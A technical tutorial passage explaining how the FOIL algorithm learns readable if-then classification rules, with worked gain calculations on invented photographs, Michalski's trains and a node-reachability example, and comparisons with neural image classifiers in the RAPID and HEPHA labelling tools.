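# Learning readable classification rules with FOIL, and how they compare with neural classifiers

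## What is being learned, and from what

FOIL (First-Order Inductive Learner) is an algorithm that learns if-then rules from examples. Ross Quinlan introduced it at the University of Sydney in *Learning Logical Definitions from Relations* (1990). Given examples that belong to a class, examples that do not, and facts about both, FOIL builds a rule that picks out the members. It can learn from a handful of examples, and people can read its rules. Researchers who still choose it over neural networks, now the usual tool for classifying images, tend to give one or both of those reasons.

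HEPHA, a tool for labelling photographs, uses FOIL to learn rules like the one below for conference rooms. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *HEPHA*, print it in symbols. In words, a photograph shows a conference room if

- it contains at least one table and no cabinet, or
- it contains a person and a microphone, and the two overlap, or
- it contains more than eight folding chairs.

Anyone can dispute that rule, since a wedding marquee also holds more than eight folding chairs. A HEPHA user who spots the problem can drag another condition into the line about chairs. Zhou and colleagues compared HEPHA with a tool that ran on ResNet18, a well-known neural network for classifying images. That tool also returned labels such as "conference room", but gave no reasons for them. A user who disagreed had no rule to edit and could only correct the label or label more photographs, after which the network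 trained again and might or might not improve.

### Rules and their parts

FOIL and neural classifiers both do *classification*, which means assigning each case to one of a fixed set of classes. Both learn from a *training set* of cases already labelled with their class. *Accuracy* is the share of cases a classifier gets right, and it matters most on *unseen cases*, which played no part in the training. High accuracy on the training set proves little, since a program could score 100% there by storing the answers. Quinlan calls the classification of unseen cases the acid test, but says he ran it in only two of his six task areas; some of the others had too few examples to hold any back.

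FOIL learns rules for one class at a time. When the class is conference rooms, the photographs of conference rooms are the *positive examples* and all other photographs are the *negative examples*. The conference room photographs become negative examples when FOIL moves on to kitchens.

The material of a rule is a stock of *predicates*. A predicate is a named property or relation that is true or false of things, such as "X contains a table" or "A overlaps B". The letters are *variables*, placeholders for whatever photograph or object one happens to be checking. A *literal* is one condition in a rule: a predicate applied to variables, or the negation of one, as in "X contains no cabinet". Literals joined by AND make a *clause*, and each bullet in the conference-room rule is a clause. The *rule* for a class is all its clauses joined by OR. A clause *covers* an example when every one of its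 literals holds of that example, and a rule covers whatever at least one of its clauses covers. (Many papers use "rule" for a single clause, so a count of rules in one paper may be a count of clauses in another.)

Zhou and colleagues give a smaller rule for the prothonotary warbler. A bird counts as one if it has a yellow breast and a yellow crown, or if it has grey wings and no stripes on its breast. A bird with grey wings and a plain white breast fails the first clause but passes the second, so the program labels it a prothonotary warbler even if it is another species.

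### The problem in its general form

FOIL is one of the early systems in *inductive logic programming* (ILP), the branch of machine learning that learns logical rules from examples and background predicates. Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, explain the task with four people. Alice and Bob are Lego builders, and Claire and Dave are estate agents. Alice and Claire enjoy Lego. Only Alice is happy. The job is to find a clause for happiness, and the candidates fare like this:

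| Candidate clause for "A is happy" | Whom it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A is a Lego builder | Alice, Bob | covers a negative |
| A is an estate agent | Claire, Dave | misses Alice, covers two negatives |
| A enjoys Lego | Alice, Claire | covers a negative |
| A is a Lego builder and an estate agent | nobody | misses Alice |
| A is a Lego builder and enjoys Lego | Alice | fits |
| A is an estate agent and enjoys Lego | Claire | misses Alice, covers a negative |

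The input consists of background knowledge B (the facts about jobs and Lego), positive examples E⁺ and negative examples E⁻. The output is a hypothesis H, a set of clauses. H is *complete* if every example e in E⁺ follows logically from B and H together (B ∪ H ⊨ e), and *consistent* if no example e in E⁻ does (B ∪ H ⊭ e). An ILP system searches the clauses it can build from the background predicates for a set that is both complete and consistent. Real data usually contain mistakes, so most systems try to cover as many positives and as few negatives as they can.

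More than one clause can meet both demands. FOIL may use negated literals, and "A enjoys Lego and is not an estate agent" also covers Alice and nobody else. The two clauses classify a nurse who enjoys Lego differently, and nothing about these four people can show which is right. Every learner therefore needs a preference among the answers that fit its examples. FOIL uses a score called gain, which favours literals that keep many positives while excluding negatives.

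*A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (2026) uses a neural network trained on millions of synthetic formulas as its learner, but the task is still to cover all the positives and none of the negatives. FOIL is also still in use. The detection system in *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* (2026) combines it with inverse entailment, a later ILP technique, and learns one set of rules to recognise compromise and another to recognise legitimate accounts.

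### Whatever is not on the list is false

The data in the Lego example do not record whether Bob likes Lego or whether Alice is an estate agent. The learner treats both as false because it makes the *closed-world assumption* that anything not listed as true is false. When this assumption applies to the class being learned, every case not listed as a member becomes a negative example.

Under the closed-world assumption, any pair not listed as a positive example counts as a negative. Quinlan illustrates this with a small network of nine nodes, which gives 81 ordered pairs. Ten of them are direct links, so the user doesn't have to list the other 71. Quinlan also describes letting the user list negatives outright or restrict the pairs by type, so that "X lives in Y" generates only pairs of a person and a city. If there are too many negatives, they can be sampled. For one task on lists, about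 330,000 combinations were possible, and Quinlan drew 10,000 negatives at random.

FOIL needs negative examples as well as positive ones. With positives alone, a clause with no conditions would cover every example without error. Negatives are easy to get in image labelling, because people label photographs of every class and the photographs of each class serve as negatives for the others.

The assumption causes errors when it is applied to the background facts. In the conference-room rule, "no cabinet" means only that the program that lists the objects in the photograph did not report one. If the program overlooked a cabinet behind an open door, the literal still evaluates to true, because the rule does not distinguish an absent object from one the program failed to detect.

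A rule also depends on which negatives the learner had. In one of Quinlan's tests, a classic exercise, FOIL had to learn what an arch is from four structures made of blocks, two of them arches. It learned that A, B and C form an arch if B is to the left of C, B supports A, and B and C do not touch. The rule does not require C to support anything, because FOIL could tell the arches from the other two structures without that condition. Quinlan concedes that FOIL would need many more structures to refine the definition.

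Rules for photographs have the same gap. *Rapid Image Labeling via Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind the learning algorithm in HEPHA, illustrates its method with a rule that labels a picture a highway if it contains no people or more than five trucks. That might work among traffic scenes, but it would also accept a kitchen with no people in it. HEPHA's indoor photographs showed only conference rooms, kitchens and bedrooms, so the rule for conference rooms, "a table and no cabinet", had to exclude only kitchens and bedrooms, and it may well accept a dining room.

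### Where FOIL came from

Quinlan traces FOIL to two older algorithms. AQ, which Ryszard Michalski began in 1969, contributed the *covering method*, which finds a set of conditions that some members of the class and no non-members meet, adds it to the rule, removes the members it covers, and repeats until none remain. ID3 was Quinlan's earlier program for building decision trees, which sort a case by testing one attribute after another. It chooses each test with a measure from information theory that favors tests that produce purer groups. FOIL takes its outer loop from AQ, adding clauses until they cover all the positives, and chooses the literals inside each clause with an information measure like ID3's.

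AQ and ID3 both need every case to fit a fixed list of attributes, like the columns of a spreadsheet. That works for age or colour but poorly for objects whose parts are connected. Quinlan gives the example of a network with at most ten nodes and at most three links from each. The network fits in thirty columns, one for each possible link, but expressing "two nodes are linked to each other" in terms of those columns takes a formula that Quinlan calls "truly horrific". With a predicate linked(X, Y), meaning "X is linked to Y", it takes only two literals, linked(X, Y) and linked(Y, X).

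Quinlan first conceived FOIL as a way to apply attribute-based learning to a task that Hinton (1986) had given a neural network in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, and the general method grew out of that. The task used two family trees, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. There were twelve relationships, such as wife and nephew, and 104 questions of the form "who are Colin's aunts?" (Margaret and Jennifer). The network learned from 100 of them and had to answer the other four. On held-out questions, FOIL got 78 of 80 right and Hinton's network got 7 of 8.

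### How a neural classifier learns

A *neural classifier* is a network of simple units that turns raw input into a class using *weights*, which are numbers on the connections between units. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) describes the training procedure and demonstrates it on the same family trees. The weights start out small and random. An example enters at the input units, and each later unit adds up its incoming signals multiplied by their weights and passes on a value that depends on the total, until the output units produce an answer. The program compares this answer with the desired one, works backwards through the layers to find how the error depends on each weight, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Hinton's network went through its 100 training examples 1,500 times. By the layout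 Hinton gives, it had 576 connections, and no single weight represents a fact about aunts. The network computes its answer about Colin through hundreds of multiplications and additions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the difficulty of understanding such networks to the way people build them, specifying how a network learns but not what it learns.

Hinton could understand part of this network. One unit mostly separated the English from the Italians, another tracked a person's generation, and a third tracked their branch of the family. It helped that the network was tiny and that Hinton shrank every weight by 0.2% after each change to make the result easier to interpret. In larger networks, a single unit often responds to several unrelated concepts. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) attributes this mainly to the network having more features to represent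 than units. Hinton remarked early on that scientists would not normally be satisfied with a theory made of a very large number of statistical "laws" whose predictions took heavy computation to work out.

For photographs, HEPHA gets its predicates from a *predicate extractor*, usually a trained neural network that detects objects such as tables and microphones, and FOIL works only with the extractor's output. A person can check every step from "table, no cabinet" to "conference room", but why the extractor detected a table is as hard to explain as a prediction by ResNet18.

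### Four grounds for comparison

The choice between a learned rule and a neural classifier turns on accuracy, scale, tolerance of wrong labels and readability.

Accuracy here means the share of unseen cases a method classifies correctly, with both methods learning from the same labelled examples. Which method is more accurate can depend on the number of examples, so a result from five photographs per class may be a poor guide to the result from five thousand.

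Scale concerns how running time and rule length change as the number of examples and predicates grows. The 1990 program could handle only 128 distinct objects, and Quinlan's tests on lists had to stop at four items.

Wrong labels are especially dangerous for a method that tries to cover every positive example and no negative ones. If someone labels a kitchen as a conference room, a learner that strictly follows both requirements must build a clause that covers it, and that clause may also cover other kitchens.

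Learned rules are usually promoted as readable. Cropper, Dumančić and colleagues (2021) argue in *Inductive logic programming at 30* that people can easily read logic programs because logic resembles natural language. That is hard to dispute for three clauses about tables and chairs. A rule of forty clauses uses the same notation, but we would have to test whether people can still follow it.

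## Describing images and records with predicates

Someone has to choose the predicates before FOIL can start. FOIL combines them and cannot invent others, so the choice determines what its rules can express. A better learning algorithm would have the same limit, because any rule written in the chosen predicates gives the same label to two cases that those predicates describe identically.

Quinlan ran into the problem of a missing predicate when he tested FOIL on Eleusis, a card game in which the dealer makes up a secret rule about which card may follow which, and the other players try to guess it from the cards accepted and rejected. In one game the rule was that a completed run of one colour must have an odd length, and that a male card may not lie next to a female one. Quinlan gave FOIL predicates for colour, odd numbers, face cards and the order of ranks and suits, but none for the sex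 of a card. FOIL concluded that a card may follow if it matches the previous card's colour, or if the current run of one colour is odd in length and the new card has an odd rank. This accounts for all but one of the accepted cards. Lavrač, Džeroski and Grobelnik tested their own learner, LINUS, on the same game in *Learning Nonrecursive Definitions of Relations with LINUS*. In one run LINUS also accounted for the remaining card, but only by adding a clause unrelated to the dealer's rule, that any non-face card may follow a card of lower rank.

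### Ten trains

The standard demonstration of what relations add is a puzzle that Michalski published in 1980. It shows ten trains, five eastbound and five westbound, and the task is to find a rule that distinguishes the two groups. Each train pulls two, three or four cars. The cars differ in length, shape, roof, wheels and load, and some carry more than one load.

Quinlan described the trains with predicates such as has-car(T, C), long(C) and open-top(C), about 180 facts in all. In 0.2 seconds FOIL found this clause, in which the arrow means "if", the commas mean "and", and ¬ means "not":

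eastbound(A) ← has-car(A, B), ¬long(B), ¬open-top(B)

In words, a train is eastbound if it has a car that is neither long nor open-topped. The clause works for a train with any number of cars, because B can be any of them. Both conditions must hold for the same car, so the clause does not cover a train with only a short open car and a long closed car.

The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Trains* (1994) puts the same ten trains into a table with one row per train and 33 columns. Two columns count the cars and the kinds of load. Twenty describe individual cars, with five columns for each of cars 2 to 5 (car 1 appears to be the engine) and a dash wherever a train has no such car. Ten record whether two given load shapes are on neighbouring cars, and the last gives the train's direction.

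In this table the eastbound rule has to name each car position separately. The table has a column for shape but none for a closed roof, and five of the shapes are closed. If every condition takes the form "this column has this value", the rule needs a clause for each combination of position and closed shape, such as "car 2 is short and elliptical" or "car 3 is short and hexagonal". That makes 4 × 5 = 20 clauses, and five eastbound trains can provide examples for at most five of them. A learner would leave out the rest and then reject an eastbound train whose short closed car had a new shape or position. A train with five cars would not fit in the table.

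The UCI table is better suited to the westbound trains because its first column gives the number of cars, for which FOIL had no predicate. When Quinlan asked for a westbound rule, FOIL found "has a long, closed car with two wheels", which covers three of the five trains. The encoding-length limit, which keeps FOIL from fitting errors in the data, then blocked any further clause. Michalski's program INDUCE can build new descriptions out of the ones it receives. It counted the cars and found that a westbound train either has three, including the engine, or has a car with a jagged top.

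A rule is *propositional* if each of its conditions could be a true-or-false column in a table with one row per case. It is *relational* if it needs variables for the parts of a case, as the eastbound clause needs B. LINUS converts relations into columns by making one for every way of applying the predicates to the variables in the conclusion, then runs an ordinary table learner on the result. Its clauses can therefore mention only variables that appear in their conclusions. The car B does not appear in "A is eastbound", so LINUS could not learn FOIL's clause.

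Tables grow even faster when the order of the parts matters. *V-LoL* (Helff, Stammer and colleagues, 2023) renders Michalski's trains as three-dimensional scenes and sorts them by several rules. Under one rule, a train is eastbound if it has a short closed car, or if a car carrying a barrel is somewhere behind a car carrying a golden vase. With a predicate for "somewhere behind", a single clause covers the second condition for a train of any length. A rule over a table needs a clause for each pair of positions, which is 6 for four cars and 45 for ten. Cropper and Dumančić give addition as an extreme case. A table of every possible sum among n numbers needs n³ columns, or a million for a hundred numbers, while a logic program defines the relation in one line.

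Quinlan and Cameron-Jones (1995), in *Induction of Logic Programs*, also used a later version of FOIL to find the sender, receiver, date, reference and logo on single-page documents. The number of components varies from page to page, and the predicates record each component's size, type and position, and which others it lines up with. For ordinary records with fixed fields, FOIL doesn't need relations and can treat each column as a variable. On a group of such tasks it did slightly better than C4.5, Quinlan's successor to ID3, especially when it could compare one column with another.

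### From a photograph to facts

HEPHA extracts predicates with a network pre-trained on other data, as does RAPID, the labelling system of Wang and colleagues. The network may output parts or measurements as well as whole objects. For a new photograph, the system runs the same network again and checks the rule against its output.

RAPID has a short list of basic predicates:

| Predicate | Meaning |
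|---|---|
| object(X, A) | object A is in image X |
| overlap(A, B) | A and B overlap in the image |
| color(A, Y) | A has colour Y |
| num(A, N) | there are N of object A |
| area(A, N) | A has area N |
| greater(N, α), smaller(N, α) | N is above, or below, the fixed number α |

The extractor changes with the task:

| Task | Extractor in RAPID | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Eye photographs, healthy or with glaucoma | BEAL, a network that outlines structures at the back of the eye | diameters, areas, cup-to-disc ratio |
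| Bird species | concept models, networks trained to report named attributes of a bird | 112 attributes, such as wing colour and tail shape |
| Occupations | a general object detector | object types, colours, overlaps |
| Traffic scenes | DETR, another object detector | object types, positions, colours, overlaps |

HEPHA's users define the predicates and import a model that can supply them. Zhou and colleagues used BEAL for the eye images and Grounding DINO, an object detector, for the everyday photographs. For rules that depend on size, they suggest the Segment Anything Model, which outlines objects.

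In the glaucoma task, the extractor, BEAL, outlines the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and the cup, the hollow in the middle of the disc. A short calculation then gives the ratio of cup to disc. After four rounds and twelve labelled eyes, RAPID's rule was that an eye has glaucoma if the ratio is greater than 0.31 and is normal if it is smaller. FOIL only had to choose this ratio from the available measurements and find the threshold of 0.31. Twelve eyes were enough because BEAL had already learned to find the disc and the cup from other people's labelled images.

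### Thresholds, filters and preferences

The 1990 version of FOIL could not learn a condition such as "greater than 0.31", because it did not handle continuous values or allow constants in literals. Quinlan's trains data avoid the need for constants by using separate predicates for two wheels and for three. Wang and colleagues present constants as their extension of FOIL, which is true of the 1990 program, but Quinlan and Cameron-Jones had already described a version with both features in 1995. That version chooses its own numerical thresholds. It uses other constants only if the user has marked them as suitable, because every extra constant means more literals to test. For example, "has a brown object" and "has a red object" are separate candidates. Thresholds add fewer candidates than they might seem to, because moving a threshold within the gap between two neighbouring values doesn't change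 which examples satisfy the condition. Twelve eyes with twelve different ratios have only eleven such gaps.

To shorten the list, RAPID scores each predicate before the search and drops those below a cut-off. The score borrows from TF-IDF, a measure that search engines use to find words that are frequent in one document and rare elsewhere:

significance = (share of positive examples with the predicate) × ln(all examples ÷ examples with the predicate)

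Suppose there are thirty photographs, ten each of cooks, farmers and teachers, and the class to learn is cooks. The counts here are invented.

| Predicate | Cooks with it (of 10) | All photographs with it (of 30) | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| bowl | 8 | 9 | 0.8 × ln(30/9) = 0.96 |
| wall | 10 | 20 | 1.0 × ln(30/20) = 0.41 |
| tree | 1 | 10 | 0.1 × ln(30/10) = 0.11 |
| person | 10 | 30 | 1.0 × ln(30/30) = 0 |

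A cut-off of 0.2 removes "tree" and "person", which seems sensible for identifying cooks. But the score judges each predicate alone, and some are useful only in combination with others. Every one of Michalski's trains has a car, so has-car scores 1 × ln(10/10) = 0, and the filter would delete a literal that the eastbound clause depends on. A predicate that is true of no positive example also scores zero, so the filter can keep "no cabinet" only if the program scores the negation as a separate predicate.

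HEPHA uses a related score, but only to rank the objects in a drop-down menu for people editing rules. The score does not use the class labels, so an object can rank first in the menu without helping to separate the classes.

Wang and colleagues noticed that predicates about object types appeared in rules far more often than any others, so RAPID tries those first and considers the rest only when a clause already contains more than a set number of object-type predicates. This saves time but risks reinforcing the dominance of object-type predicates in the rules.

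People can change the vocabulary as well. In HEPHA a user can add a condition to a clause, remove one (though it can come back), lock a clause so that it survives the next round of learning, or ban it so that it cannot return. Removing irrelevant predicates matters most when examples are few. If each of the 112 bird attributes were a coin toss unrelated to species, a given attribute or its negation would perfectly separate three birds of the right species from three of other species one time in 32. About 3.5 of the 112 would therefore do so by luck. With six of each, the expected number falls to about 0.05.

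Adding predicates is harder because the extractor must be able to detect them. Zhou and colleagues imagine an ecologist adding crabs to a rule for mangrove forest, which improves the rule only if the detector finds crabs. One participant in their study wanted to know why no rule would label a particular image, to work out which predicates were missing. HEPHA could not explain this, and Zhou and colleagues list it as future work.

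### Mostly presence and absence

Wang and colleagues print RAPID's best rules. These classify a photograph as showing a cook if it contains a bowl, a cabinet or food, and a farmer if it contains a tree or grass, or has no wall. They classify a road as downtown if there is a building, and as a highway if there is a fence or a truck, or no mountain. These conditions only test whether an object is present. Each could be a yes-or-no column in a table, so the rules are propositional in effect, and ID3 could have learned from that table.

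The apparent exceptions also reduce to single columns or unconnected conditions. One clause for teachers requires a woman and something brown, but no variable connects the two, so a brown door would meet the second condition. The glaucoma clauses do link their variables, but each eye has only one ratio, which could be stored as a single column. None of the rules for cooks, teachers, farmers, downtowns or highways uses overlap. RAPID's preference for object types is probably part of the reason. Its clauses average 1.5 conditions for occupations and 1.1 for traffic, so most are complete before overlap would be added.

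Overlaps and counts help distinguish classes that contain the same objects in different arrangements or numbers. A kitchen can have a folding chair or two, which is why HEPHA's conference-room rule requires more than eight. The rule also includes the condition that a person overlaps a microphone, which might separate a speaker from someone with a microphone across the room. "Overlaps" is a weaker condition than "holds", because a person standing well behind a microphone can overlap it in a photograph.

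HEPHA writes that condition with the names of object types, as in Overlap(person, microphone), while RAPID uses variables, as in overlap(A, B). HEPHA's version is still only a column in a table, one of 1,225 if there are 50 object types to pair. It cannot express that the same person overlaps both a microphone and a lectern, because that requires a variable for the person, just as the rule about trains needed one for the car.

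### Signs of a poor vocabulary

Before learning any rules, we can group examples that have the same description and check whether their labels differ. Suppose 40 photographs are all described as "person, wall, table", but 25 show teachers and 15 show cooks. Any rule that uses only the available predicates will misclassify at least 15 of them. Either some labels are wrong or the predicates leave out whatever people used to tell teachers from cooks. Relational descriptions are harder to compare, because the third car of one train may correspond to the first car of another.

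People can find detector errors by comparing the facts with the photographs, and HEPHA helps by drawing boxes around the objects it detected. Inconsistent errors add noise to the examples, while consistent errors are harder to notice. If a detector reports every whiteboard as a television, "contains a television" may identify conference rooms quite well, and the rule will be accurate but misleading. A specialised field may have no suitable network at all. Wang and colleagues expect this to be rare and suggest falling back on older hand-designed methods such as SIFT, which finds distinctive local patterns in an image. But a condition about a local pattern with no everyday name loses much of the readability that was the reason for using rules.

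A poor vocabulary can also produce a long rule full of odd clauses. Lavrač and colleagues show the extreme case in a toy problem with three positive examples. LINUS found a two-clause rule when it had two background predicates, but without them its rule was a list of the three examples, which could not cover any other example.

RAPID's bird rules have almost ten clauses per species, against one per class for the eye images. The rule for the orange-crowned warbler has fifteen. One accepts any bird whose eyes are not black, another any bird with a red breast, and a third any bird with yellow legs and a black belly. The rule for the Nashville warbler accepts any bird shaped like a sandpiper. FOIL may not have produced every clause, because in each round a script standing in for a human expert replaced one clause with one that the researchers had written. The descriptions of the birds are also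 inconsistent, and Wang and colleagues mention that Kentucky warblers are recorded with eight wing colours. A single wrong label can also produce a senseless clause, so finding the cause means checking the photographs the clause covers to see whether the bird is a different species or an orange-crowned warbler in evening light.

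## Building a rule one condition at a time

Once each photograph has a list of the predicates that are true of it, FOIL can start building the rule. It uses two nested loops. The inner loop builds a single clause, adding literals until the clause covers no negative examples. The outer loop starts new clauses until at least one clause covers each positive example.

```
rule = empty
remaining = all positive examples
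while remaining is not empty:
    clause = empty
    pos = remaining
    neg = all negative examples
    while neg is not empty:
        literal = candidate with the highest gain on pos and neg
        add literal to clause
        pos = members of pos that satisfy literal
        neg = members of neg that satisfy literal
    add clause to rule
    remove the members of pos from remaining
return rule
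```

A clause with no literals covers every example, and each literal narrows its coverage. An example that fails one literal can never satisfy the clause, so the inner loop drops it from the lists. The loop stops as soon as the list of negatives is empty, which is why FOIL's definition of an arch never mentioned the second support.

After learning each clause, FOIL's outer loop removes the positives that the clause covers, because a positive needs only one clause to cover it. It keeps all the negatives for learning the next clause, because no clause may cover a negative.

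At each step, FOIL adds the literal that looks best and keeps it. Mooney explains in the lecture slides *Rule Learning* that FOIL uses this greedy search because finding the smallest set of clauses that covers all the positive examples is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. The search can run into dead ends. The full program can also stop either loop early when some labels may be wrong.

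### Scoring a literal

The score comes from information theory, which measures how much a message tells its receiver. Suppose a partly built clause covers p positives and n negatives, and someone picks one of them at random and announces that it is positive. If all of them are positive, the announcement tells us nothing. If half are positive, it is worth one *bit*, the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. If a quarter are, it is worth two bits. In general the announcement is worth

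I = −log₂( p / (p + n) ) bits

A useful literal raises the share of positives among the covered examples, and I falls. The fall is the number of bits by which the literal makes each positive easier to pick out. FOIL multiplies it by the number of positives that satisfy the literal:

gain = positives kept × (I before − I after)

The gain is zero if the share of positives stays the same and negative if it drops. When no negatives are left, I after is zero, so each positive kept adds the full value of I before to the gain.

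The multiplication matters because *purity*, the share of positives among the examples covered, is a poor guide by itself. Suppose there are 50 positives and 50 negatives. One literal, "contains a parrot", covers a single positive and no negatives, so its purity is 100%. Another covers all 50 positives and one negative, for a purity of 98%. Purity alone would choose the first literal, but its gain is only 1 × 1 = 1, while the second's is 50 × (1 − 0.029) = 48.6. Fürnkranz and Flach (2005), in *ROC ’n’ Rule Learning*, describe the weight as "a bias for generality". They also point out that a learner guided by purity can always keep adding conditions until its clause covers one positive and nothing else, which amounts to memorising the training set.

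The bias is fairly mild, though. In one of Mooney's exercises, the positives are a small red circle and a big red circle, and the negatives are a small red triangle, a big blue circle and a medium red circle. "Red" and "circle" tie for the highest gain at 0.64, and Mooney's learner takes "red". Next, "circle" would keep both positives and one negative, for a gain of 0.83, while "big" would keep one positive and no negatives, for a gain of 1.00. The learner therefore adds "big", even though it covers fewer positives, and ends up with two clauses, "red and big" and "small and circle".

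### Twelve photographs

The whole procedure can be done by hand on a small dataset. Here are twelve invented photographs, six of conference rooms and six of other rooms, with the objects a detector found in each.

| Photographs | Room | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| C1, C2 | conference room | table, person |
| C3, C4 | conference room | table |
| C5 | conference room | microphone, person |
| C6 | conference room | microphone |
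| K1, K2 | kitchen | table, cabinet |
| K3 | kitchen | cabinet, person |
| B1 | bedroom | bed, person |
| B2 | bedroom | bed |
| B3 | bedroom | bed, cabinet |

FOIL may test for the presence or absence of each of the five kinds of object, which gives ten candidate literals. The empty clause covers six positives and six negatives, so I before adding a literal is −log₂(6/12) = 1 bit.

| Literal | Positives kept | Negatives kept | I after | Gain |
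|---|---|---|---|---|
| no cabinet | 6 | 2 | 0.415 | **3.51** |
| no bed | 6 | 3 | 0.585 | 2.49 |
| microphone | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| table | 4 | 2 | 0.585 | 1.66 |
| person | 3 | 2 | 0.737 | 0.79 |
| cabinet | 0 | 4 | none | 0 |
| bed | 0 | 3 | none | 0 |
| no person | 3 | 4 | 1.222 | −0.67 |
| no table | 2 | 4 | 1.585 | −1.17 |
| no microphone | 4 | 6 | 1.322 | −1.29 |

The condition "no cabinet" is true of all six conference rooms and two of the bedrooms, B1 and B2. Purity rises from 6/12 to 6/8, so I falls from 1 to 0.415, and the gain is 6 × 0.585 = 3.51. "Microphone" is true only of conference rooms, but of just two of them, so it ranks third.

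Fürnkranz and Flach give a rough way to predict such rankings without logarithms. If c is the purity before the literal is added, then among literals that improve the purity the gain behaves approximately like (1 − c) × positives kept − c × negatives kept. Here c is one half, so the approximation is half the difference between the two counts: 2 for "no cabinet", 1.5 for "no bed", 1 for both "microphone" and "table", and 0.5 for "person". This order matches that of the exact formula, except that the exact formula ranks the purer of the two tied literals higher. The approximation gets worse as c approaches zero, and c is often small under the closed-world assumption because negatives far outnumber positives.

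FOIL adds "no cabinet" and drops the four photographs that contain one. Six positives and two negatives remain, so I before is now 0.415.

| Literal | Positives kept | Negatives kept | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| no bed | 6 | 0 | **2.49** |
| table | 4 | 0 | 1.66 |
| microphone | 2 | 0 | 0.83 |
| person | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| no person | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| bed | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| no microphone | 4 | 2 | −0.68 |
| no table | 2 | 2 | −1.17 |

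The literal "person" scored 0.79 earlier, but it no longer helps identify conference rooms. Of the eight remaining photographs, three of the four with a person are conference rooms, the same proportion as in the four without one. FOIL has to score the literals again at every step because their usefulness changes as the rule grows.

FOIL then adds "no bed", which removes the last two negatives and completes the clause "no cabinet and no bed". The clause covers all six positives, so the outer loop stops too and the rule has a single clause. The two gains add up to 6.00, which is the six positives times the one bit that each was worth at the start. The gains always add up this way when a clause excludes every negative without losing a positive or adding a variable.

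The clause names nothing that a conference room contains, which readers may find odd. Choosing "table" would have produced "table and no cabinet", the first clause in HEPHA's conference-room rule, but "table" loses C5 and C6 and scores 1.66 against 2.49. Zhou and colleagues allow HEPHA to negate any predicate, as the 1990 FOIL does. *Heuristic Based Induction of Answer Set Programs* (2018) criticises FOIL for handling negation by adding "not L" to the candidates for every L, which can produce rules that miss the concept.

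### The same photographs without negation

Suppose a user forbids negated literals. Five candidates remain, and "microphone" now has the highest gain, 2.00. It covers no negative examples, so the clause is finished after one literal. The outer loop then removes C5 and C6.

FOIL starts the second clause with the four remaining positives, C1 to C4, and all six negatives. Before any literal is added, I is −log₂(4/10) = 1.32. "Table" keeps four positives and two negatives, for a gain of 4 × (1.32 − 0.585) = 2.95, and "person" keeps two of each, for a gain of 2 × (1.32 − 1) = 0.64. FOIL adds "table", so the clause now covers C1 to C4 and the negatives K1 and K2. "Person" removes both kitchens and keeps C1 and C2, for a gain of 2 × 0.585 = 1.17, and no other literal has a gain above zero. The second clause is "table and person".

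The positives C3 and C4 remain. The information before adding a literal is −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits. The only literal true of either photograph is "table". Adding it leaves the clause covering two positives, C3 and C4, and two negatives, K1 and K2, for a gain of 2 × (2 − 1) = 2.00. Every candidate then has zero gain, because adding "table" again changes nothing and the other four literals are false of both positives.

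The detector found only a table in C3, but found both a table and a cabinet in K1. Any condition of the form "contains this object" that is true of C3 is therefore also true of K1, so even a better search could not find a clause without negation that covers C3 but not K1. FOIL needs the condition "no cabinet" to tell them apart.

The program should also reject any literal that keeps no positives. The gain formula is undefined for such a literal because it takes the logarithm of zero, but Mooney's traces show a gain of zero. A program that simply takes the highest gain may add "person" to the stuck clause, which would then cover no positives and no negatives. The inner loop would accept this clause because it covers no negatives, the outer loop would remove nothing, and the program would build the same clause forever.

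### A misprint in RAPID's formula

Wang and colleagues print the gain formula without one of its plus signs. In their notation, Tᵢ⁺ and Tᵢ⁻ are the numbers of positives and negatives before the new literal, Tᵢ₊₁⁺ and Tᵢ₊₁⁻ are the numbers after it, and Tᵢ⁺⁺ is the number of positives kept. The correct formula is

gain = Tᵢ⁺⁺ × [ log₂( Tᵢ₊₁⁺ / (Tᵢ₊₁⁺ + Tᵢ₊₁⁻) ) − log₂( Tᵢ⁺ / (Tᵢ⁺ + Tᵢ⁻) ) ]

In the printed version, the first denominator is Tᵢ₊₁⁺ Tᵢ₊₁⁻, the product of the two counts, but it should be their sum. With the product, "no cabinet", "table" and "person" would all score exactly zero on the twelve photographs, "no bed" would score −3.51, and "microphone" would cause a division by zero, so anyone who copied the formula into a program would notice quickly. *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* gives the formula correctly.

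The description of RAPID's inner loop has a similar mistake. According to the text, the loop removes the negatives that have all the attributes in the clause. It should keep those, because the clause still covers them and the next literal has to exclude them. As written, the loop would stop only when the clause covered every negative. The pseudocode also doesn't handle the case where the user has banned the best clause. The program discards the clause but changes nothing else, so the next pass would find it again. RAPID's published rules suggest that the actual code does something more sensible.

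### New variables

So far each example has been a single photograph. The search changes when a literal brings in a variable of its own. Quinlan demonstrates this with the network of nine nodes, numbered 0 to 8, and its ten one-way links:

| Node | Links to |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 3 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 and 4 |
| 4 | 5 and 6 |
| 6 | 8 |
| 7 | 6 and 8 |
| 2, 5 and 8 | none |

FOIL has to learn can-reach(X, Y), which is true when a chain of one or more links leads from X to Y. Of the 81 pairs of nodes, 19 are positive examples and the other 62 are negative.

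The first clause takes one literal. linked(X, Y) is true of ten pairs, all of them positive, so its gain is 10 × log₂(81/19) = 20.9. The clause is

can-reach(X, Y) ← linked(X, Y)

Nine positives remain, the pairs that need two or more links. They lead from node 0 to 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, from node 3 to 5, 6 and 8, and from node 4 to 8. The training set again includes the 62 negatives.

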